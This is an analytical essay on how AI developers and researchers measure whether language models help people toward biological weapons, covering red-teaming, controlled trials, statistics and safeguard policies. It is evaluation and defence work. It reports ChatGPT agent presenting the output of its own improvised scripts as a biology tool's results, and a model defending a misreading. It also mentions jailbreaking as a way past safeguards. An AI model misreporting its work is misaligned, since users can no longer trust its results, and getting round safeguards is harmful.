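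These omissions do not show that models are safe. Ho and Berg point out that virologists do not generally consider hands-on skill a much bigger obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding safeguards. That seems right for a precaution that leaves the model available to nearly everyone, but the same evidence would be a weak basis for banning a model.

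### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers can follow up on an answer, probe its weak points and try another approach, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5 to judge how willingly it answered risky questions and how far its knowledge went. They thought its refusals would probably limit the help it gave novices, but that its high-level advice might still help experienced people plan their research. The model also misread a scientific paper and defended the error until an expert pointed it out.

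A novice might never have noticed that mistake. In red-teaming Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert's good results with a model are therefore poor evidence of what a novice could do with it, because the expert supplies some of the judgement the model lacks.

Anthropic's red-teamers include specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. Each develops a catastrophic scenario with the model and rates its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. They also rate how feasible the resulting plan is, from 0 to 3. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for its help, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable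 to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0.

This disagreement is not surprising, because the chemists worked on their own scenarios, and a model may be much stronger on one than on another. Specialists also differ in how much they already know, so an answer that saves one person a week may contain nothing new for another. Skill with the model matters too. Anthropic says that even researchers with long experience of language models find it hard to get the most scientific help out of them. Three chemists are too few to separate these explanations.

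The numbers matter because Anthropic relies on these opinions for its most serious decisions. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, mainly because red-teamers had reported weaknesses in it. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the decision but objects that it may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

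### Warning levels below the threshold

More experts would make the ratings steadier, but any evidence that a model has crossed a threshold will still be indirect, because no laboratory can ethically test weapon-making from start to finish. A developer would need evidence covering nearly the whole process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it is easier to argue that it has not, by pointing to a single missing or doubtful step.

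In a planning exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, spend 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Those weaknesses are real, and the exercise involved no laboratory work, but developers will be able to cite some weakness of this kind for a long time, even as models become more dangerous.

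A developer can reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic does this for CB-1, treating its strongest models as having reached the threshold even though it cannot say so with full confidence. It has taken a middle course on CB-2. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it added restrictions on advanced biological research anyway. No prior commitment required this precaution, and a company under more commercial pressure could have decided otherwise.

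One proposal for such cases is to keep the existing thresholds and add intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would concern a particular obstacle, such as planning or laboratory work. It would depend on something a developer can measure, like how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which results trigger which safeguards. Partial evidence would then lead to some restraint, and a developer that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

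The proposal does not say where the levels should be, and choosing them would be difficult because Anthropic has found its existing thresholds ambiguous. Question sets would also make poor triggers. A warning level set at the median virologist's VCT score would have applied to Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, before the test was available, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. Measurements of people working with a model would probably stay informative for longer, but they take more time and money to collect.

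## Trials that compare people with and without a model

A controlled trial adds the internet-only group that the MIT class lacked. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups should differ only by chance and in access to the model, so a difference in results too large to be chance is a measure of uplift.

These trials are hard to run well in biology, even when participants do a safe substitute for the real task. Participants are expensive to recruit and supervise, and each of them may learn something about making weapons. Most trials have therefore been small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

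### Two early studies of written plans

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play non-state attackers planning a biological attack. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 12 main teams. Eight, chosen at random, could use a language model as well as the internet, while the other four had only the internet. The teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work no more than 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, but nobody assessed how well the teams could have carried them out.

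Plans made with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans made without one, according to AI CERTs. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. The trial found no evidence that models helped, but it could not rule out some benefit. If the p-value came from a standard two-sided test, the margin of error was about one point in each direction, and a true gain of about three-quarters of a point would still fit the data. AI CERTs also reports that the highest score went to a team that concentrated on jailbreaks. This suggests that results may depend on skill with the model, though one team is weak evidence.

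RAND's careful summary of the finding was that the models then available did not measurably change the risk. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to a stronger claim in the final report and press release, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. The teams only wrote plans, so the study could not support a conclusion about attacks.

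OpenAI published a larger study in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any particular weapon.

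Specialists graded the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. The model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students, although this may only be because people copied down detail the model had written. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier.

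The study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of GPT-4's safeguards, so it does not establish that experts gain more from a model than students do. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get without AI than it had expected. A quick search turned up detailed methods and troubleshooting tips. Because biological terrorism has still been rare, OpenAI thought the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or practical expertise. If so, even a clear improvement in written answers might add little to the danger.

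### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but that result depended on a correction for running many tests. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs and accepts any result that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time should expect about one to appear to work. The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of such false positives by dividing the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. OpenAI compared accuracy on five tasks in each of two groups, so correcting for those 10 comparisons alone would lower the limit to 0.5 percent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would not have needed the correction and would have been significant.

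Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in *When looked at carefully* that this single test was the right one. He pointed out that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI's study had an obvious main question, whether a model makes people more accurate. He also noted that failing to find a significant effect does not prove there is none, particularly with only 25 people in each arm.

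Marcus was right about the main test, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He highlighted the formulation task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17 percent of the time. The experts with GPT-4 also did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to winning five coin flips in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the GPT-4 group could have come out ahead on all five because it happened to include slightly better biologists.

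OpenAI partly agreed with this criticism in advance. It said that standard statistical methods mainly prevent false alarms, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities should guard at least as much against missing a danger. Its headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" is hard to defend because "at most" implies an upper limit, and by OpenAI's own account the study could detect only very large effects. The results supported OpenAI's call for more testing but were poor grounds for reassurance.

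### Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind to test whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the result contributed to its decision in May 2025 to adopt ASL-3 safeguards for the model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people for each group through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. They had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need.

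In a September 2025 post, Anthropic described the trials as a way to learn whether a model's knowledge was useful in practice. According to a passage from the post quoted by AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models "received much higher scores" and their plans had "substantially fewer critical failures". The drop in critical failures is more informative, because one failed stage is enough to stop an attack.

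The trial's two days of planning covered only the beginning of a dangerous project. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. The groups were also small, so one or two unusually able participants among 8 to 10 people could change the average.

Ho and Berg thought this trial's threshold made little sense. It was five times the control group's score of 25 percent, which would be 125 percent. Uplift measured as a ratio of scores can rise only so far when people already do fairly well without a model.

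### Novices on computer-based tasks

The main result of a February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, depends on the choice of measure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices questions and coding problems from eight tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some people had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices had much more time than OpenAI's participants, from 90 minutes for a single virology question to 13 hours for the longest problem.

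Novices with only the internet were right about 5 percent of the time, and those with models were right a little over 17 percent of the time. There are three common ways to express this improvement:

- The difference is 12 percentage points.
- The ratio of accuracies is 0.17 ÷ 0.05, or 3.4.
- The ratio of odds is (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 3.9.

Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 5 percent chance is odds of 5 to 95. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Rounding in the two percentages probably accounts for most of the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. Their abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", which is misleading because a rise that large in accuracy itself would have brought it to about 21 percent.

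The ratio of two success rates is close to the odds ratio when success is rare, but the two differ widely when it is common. On one coding task about gene fragments, the average score rose from 16.7 percent without models to 77.8 percent with them. Treated as chances of success, these scores give a ratio of 4.7 but an odds ratio of about 17. Both figures are correct, but reading the odds ratio to mean that people were 17 times as likely to succeed would greatly overstate the effect.

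The same choice of measure changes the meaning of Anthropic's fivefold threshold. If the control group scores 25 percent, five times that score is 125 percent, which no group could reach. But a score of 25 percent corresponds to odds of one to three, and five times those odds is five to three, or 62.5 percent, which a group could reach. This is only an illustration, because scores on a written plan are not chances of success, but it shows why a developer should state which measure it will use before it sees the result.

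On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices' average score rose from 5.1 percent without a model to 27.7 percent with one, above the 22.2 percent that Zhang and colleagues report for experts. On a related test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for experts. Experts still scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3. However, experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90, so these comparisons favor the novices. The novices' initial VCT score was also very low, close to what random guessing would score on the shortest questions.

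Models showed no benefit in one long exercise about designing a virus, where novices with only the internet scored 58.2 percent and those with models scored 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, much of a model's value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.

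The large overall effect is convincing for these people and tasks, but the sample was small. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves controls well for differences in ability. However, the 10 are not necessarily representative of novices in general, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the coding problems, usually one problem each.

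Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of trouble with safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly limit dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the questions were ordinary research questions that safeguards are not meant to block, so participants who mentioned no trouble may not have encountered any. The figure does suggest that refusals would not stop a novice from getting this kind of help.

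### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Novices in these four studies only had to produce answers, plans or code. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices do laboratory work instead. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in the biological sciences. The study ran from June to August 2025 and gave each person up to 39 four-hour sessions. Earlier laboratory studies were short or involved at most 10 people.

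Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before the assignment. Participants then worked in a fully equipped laboratory. They were told only the goal of each task and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

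The first of five tasks was to practise accurate pipetting. Participants then had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The middle three tasks represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main question was how many people would complete all three. Hong and colleagues registered this question in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used a model.

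The counts for most individual tasks below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.19 |
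| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.76 |

Slightly fewer people with models than without completed the core tasks, and no individual result was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The cell culture result came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, and the p-value fell to 0.025.

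That smaller p-value needs some caution because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the benefit of random assignment, since those doing badly may have been more likely to leave. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks they tested after pipetting would have made the result non-significant. Still, people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, so some benefit on that task seems likely.

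Hong and colleagues also looked for partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The result suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

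Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold a tool, which is hard to explain in text. But the rating does not quite show that YouTube was more useful than AI, because people in the model group could choose among products from three companies and their votes for AI may have been split. People with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, which is a clearer sign of disappointment than the rating. People without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

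### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the trial had little statistical power, meaning that it had a poor chance of detecting a real effect of moderate size. The usual way to describe power is to ask how large an effect a trial would detect four times in five. When researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a good approximation is

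*p*₁ − *p*₀ = 2.8 × √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ *n*)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are again the chances of success without and with a model, and *n* is the number of people in each group, here about 76. If 5 percent of the control group finished, the trial would detect a rise four times in five only if models raised the figure to about 19 percent. With the 6.6 percent who actually finished, models would have had to raise it to about 22 percent, more than three times as high.

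Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, and their own calculation is somewhat more favourable. They estimated a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent. They estimated only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12 percent. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

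The tasks proved much harder than the trial's design assumed. Its planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group. Both forecasts overestimated how well novices would do and how much the models would help them.

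The trial's results make gains as large as those forecast very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. The planners had expected a gain of 21.6 points and the surveyed forecasters one of 15, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The interval still just includes a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That would also double the expected deaths from the same number of attempts, so the trial does not rule out a serious effect.

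### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

On the computer-based tasks, novices with a model had about four times the odds of success of those without one. In the laboratory, the best-supported result was for cell culture, where the odds were only about 1.8 times as high with a model. The two studies used models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model quality is unlikely to explain much of the gap. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the studies the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI's biological risk empirically.

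The most obvious explanation is that the work takes hands-on skill. A novice with a correct answer may still kill the cells through poor technique, and may not be able to describe what went wrong well enough for a model to help.

This explanation fits the popularity of YouTube better than it fits the results for individual tasks. Cell culture depends heavily on practical skill, yet models seemed to help most with that task. Assembling DNA involves more planning and sequence analysis, which should suit a language model, but the model group did slightly worse at it. The trial's planners had expected models to raise success only from 53 to 58 percent in cell culture, but from 58.5 to 85.5 percent in assembling DNA.

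Records of participants' conversations help explain this. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones. The laboratory trial therefore exposed gaps in the models' knowledge as well as in the novices' practical skills. Written tests can miss these gaps in the models' knowledge if they do not require the same kind of answer.

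Novices also struggle to use models well. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, almost twice the average for novices with models. Someone who does not know the subject may reject a correct answer, accept a wrong one or ask the wrong question. In the laboratory, about 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though some problems, such as unhealthy cells, are easier to show than describe.

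Better training might therefore increase uplift, but the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more heavily or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Skilled use could still matter, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, so heavy use could reflect difficulty as well as skill. A trial that randomly gave some model users much more training would be a better test.

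The studies also differed in how many results they collected from each person. Zhang and colleagues' written questions gave many results per person, so an improvement showed up clearly even though most answers were wrong. The laboratory trial's main measure gave one result per person, and success required finishing three difficult tasks. A model might have helped people with two of them without changing that result. This explains why the laboratory trial could miss a moderate benefit, but not why its estimates for individual tasks were also lower.

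Time may also have mattered. The control group in the laboratory had eight weeks to find good instructions and videos, and could repeat failed attempts as often as the schedule allowed. Models help less when people have plenty of time to find the same information elsewhere. The virus-design problem supports this, since models gave no advantage once everyone had the right paper. An attacker working in secret might also have months to search, so a study that allows only an hour or two per question may exaggerate how much a model would help them.

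### Who and what the trials leave out

The laboratory trial was in some ways much easier than making a weapon, so its absolute success rates are a poor guide to real attacks. Participants did not have to build a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or join the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified parts of the DNA work. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours, work with other people or start with more experience. None of these differences shows whether models would help real attackers more or less than they helped these students.

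*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the focus on novices because models will help experts first, and help for experts matters more for the worst outcomes. OpenAI's 2024 results are consistent with this but support it only weakly, because only the experts used an unrestricted version of GPT-4. An expert can already do the practical work and spot many of a model's mistakes, so the obstacles that limited the students might not limit an expert much.

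The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts, so giving them the skill would do the most to weaken the protection that scarce expertise provides. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that a useful assessment of the risk requires both a sound account of how AI would increase it and a robust way to test that account. By that standard, a developer can learn a good deal from a trial of undergraduates about whether a model reaches its threshold for helping novices, but very little about whether the model might help a trained virologist develop something new.

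Both 2026 studies also tested models that developers have since replaced. The newer models score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but nobody can tell from those scores how laboratory success rates would change, because o3 had already outscored nearly all the virologists and still made little difference to the students. Newer models may help most with assembling DNA, where the models' wrong answers were a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools released since their trial make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing procedures. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do, and they also expect novices to get better at using models.

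## Biological safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

By the time the novices in the laboratory trial finished their work in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Both companies acknowledged that they did not know whether their models needed them. They added the safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models could help a novice make a weapon, though neither company had shown that its model could.

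### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's policy included a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crossed the threshold for these safeguards if it had "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background.

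From October 2024, Anthropic required the stricter safeguards for a model unless there was a positive case that it was far enough below the threshold. The safeguards could therefore apply without proof that the model had this ability. Anthropic set this burden of proof seven months before it made a difference.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to reach the threshold soon. The company decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to get practice in improving them.

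Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the CBRN tests. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, and some outside testers found its performance "qualitatively different" from that of any model they had tested before. The results of Anthropic's small weapons-acquisition trial were consistent with these findings. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and described the safeguards as "a precautionary measure". It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

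This is thin evidence of danger, because a comparison with an older model shows that capability is rising but not how close it is to the threshold. The tests also had little influence on the immediate decision, which Anthropic had already made. But they did help distinguish between models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, had improved less and did not come close to the threshold, so it kept the lighter safeguards.

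The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check each prompt and response in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of three kinds of use and then generated artificial examples of each: prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help with a weapon. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

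Anthropic expected an attacker to need many answers over weeks or months, so the classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work broadly and reliably. They are not meant to withhold single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Slower monitoring systems look for jailbreaks the classifiers missed, and outsiders can earn a reward for reporting one. Anthropic aims to retrain the classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days or weeks.

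Classifiers don't help if someone steals the model's weights and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a theft.

### ChatGPT agent and High capability

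In June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach its High capability threshold. It argued that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it was treating the agent as High capability, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

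The test results were mixed:

- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42 percent.
- On 350 questions about virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 percent.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, every model tested beat the 63 percent that marked the top fifth of PhD experts. None reached the 80 percent that experts achieved by consensus.

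SecureBio found that the agent was roughly as capable as OpenAI's o3 except on tasks that required searching through many sources. SecureBio gave the agent ten hard questions of this kind that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few for much confidence, and choosing ones that o3 tended to fail made a gap more likely. In another test, the agent could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

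Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, particularly for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model across it. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before, because a developer could find every step harmless while the total danger grew. But the argument would have supported stricter safeguards one model earlier or later almost equally well, so it doesn't show when to adopt them.

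The change was less abrupt than the new label suggests, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it rated below High. OpenAI trains its models to refuse openly dangerous requests. On subjects such as virology, where the same answer could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, the models give the public general explanations without step-by-step laboratory guidance. Automated monitors block suspicious responses and refer some conversations to human reviewers. OpenAI tests these safeguards by pairing biologists with people skilled at jailbreaks, since the biologists seldom know how to get past safeguards and the jailbreakers often cannot tell whether an answer is dangerous.

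According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's. In August 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons, a level set below the threshold itself. Like Anthropic, Google added safeguards while it continued testing.

### Acting on proof and acting on doubt

Two developers can see the same results and make opposite decisions if one waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards and the other adds them unless it can rule danger out. The first would have released Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent with ordinary safeguards. Neither developer weighs the drawbacks of the safeguards, which matter a great deal when the evidence is uncertain.

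Suppose that a safeguard costs *C* and might prevent a loss of *L*. If *p* is the chance that it does prevent the loss, it is worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In an example with invented numbers, a filter costs $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to users, and a possible attack would do $100 billion of damage. The cost divided by the damage (*C* ÷ *L*) is 0.0005, so the filter is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of preventing the attack.

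The chance that the filter prevents an attack in a given year, *p*, is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold. If it has, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone will use it to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the filter would stop half of these attacks. Then *p* is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the filter prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, twice its annual cost of $50 million.

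The table shows how the answer changes with the chance that the model is dangerous. Its assumptions are that a developer waiting for proof wants to be 95 percent sure the model is dangerous, and that a developer trying to rule out danger wants the chance to be below 1 percent.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected damage prevented each year | Add the filter if waiting for proof? | Add it until danger is excluded? | Add it if worth the cost? |
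|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5 million | No | No | No |
| 5% | $25 million | No | Yes | No |
| 20% | $100 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 97% | $485 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, the filter is worth using once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. A developer that waited for proof of danger would leave a worthwhile filter off over a very wide range of probabilities. But one that used the filter until danger was ruled out would sometimes use it when it wasn't worthwhile, as in the 5 percent row. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore an incomplete reason for a safeguard, because it could describe a chance of 1 in 3 or 1 in 3,000.

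More burdensome restraint needs stronger evidence. Suppose withholding the model would cost $5 billion a year and prevent every attack that depended on it. If there were a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage a year, withholding it would prevent an expected $200 million of damage a year, far less than the cost.

Tests of the model mostly inform one of these numbers, the chance that the model is dangerous. The yearly chance of an attack matters just as much, but it is largely a guess. If that chance were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the filter would break even only if the model were certain to be dangerous. Someone who believes very few people want to commit mass murder with a virus can therefore accept every test result and still reject the safeguard.

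### When a large enough loss justifies anything

A critic can object that this reasoning has no limit. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the same filter is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 10,000, and no test could rule out a chance that small. If the chance were 20 percent, withholding the model would also be justified, since it would prevent an expected $200 billion of damage at a cost of $5 billion. A still larger loss, such as human extinction, could justify almost any restraint on almost any model.

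The usual reply is that evidence must make a threat plausible before anyone multiplies its probability by the size of the possible loss. A threat is plausible if there is a specific route to harm, people who might take it, and some evidence that the model helps with a step that would otherwise stop them. Without these, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is only a guess, and it is easy to make an equally unsupported guess about the harm a safeguard could do. For example, a filter might delay the research behind a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. A calculation that includes imagined losses from misuse should also include imagined losses like this one.

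By this standard, the threat from Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent was plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI had both specified the kind of person they were worried about, and testers had found the models useful on difficult parts of the work. The companies used the same reasoning to leave Sonnet 4 and o3 below their thresholds, so they did not decide every case on the size of the possible loss alone.

The reply leaves the meaning of "plausible" open, and people who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about what counts as plausible. It also works better against speculative threats than against ones that are well understood but rare. Biological weapons are real, and the disagreement is mostly about how much difference a chatbot makes. In such cases, a developer can limit how much very large possible losses influence its decisions by starting with light safeguards and requiring more evidence before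 it imposes more burdensome ones.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

A safeguard adopted under uncertainty should be open to both tightening and loosening. Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its policy, so readers can compare the dates of those changes with the release dates of its models.

| Date | Change to the policy | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model needs stricter safeguards unless Anthropic can show that it is far enough below a threshold | No Anthropic model yet required ASL-3 |
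| March 2025 | A new threshold covers help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources | Anthropic was preparing ASL-3 safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Opus 4 launched about a week later |
| February 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons are split into non-novel and novel ones, and the commitment to pause disappears | Models passed most quick biology tests |
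| 26 May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons has a new definition | Mythos 5 launched two weeks later |

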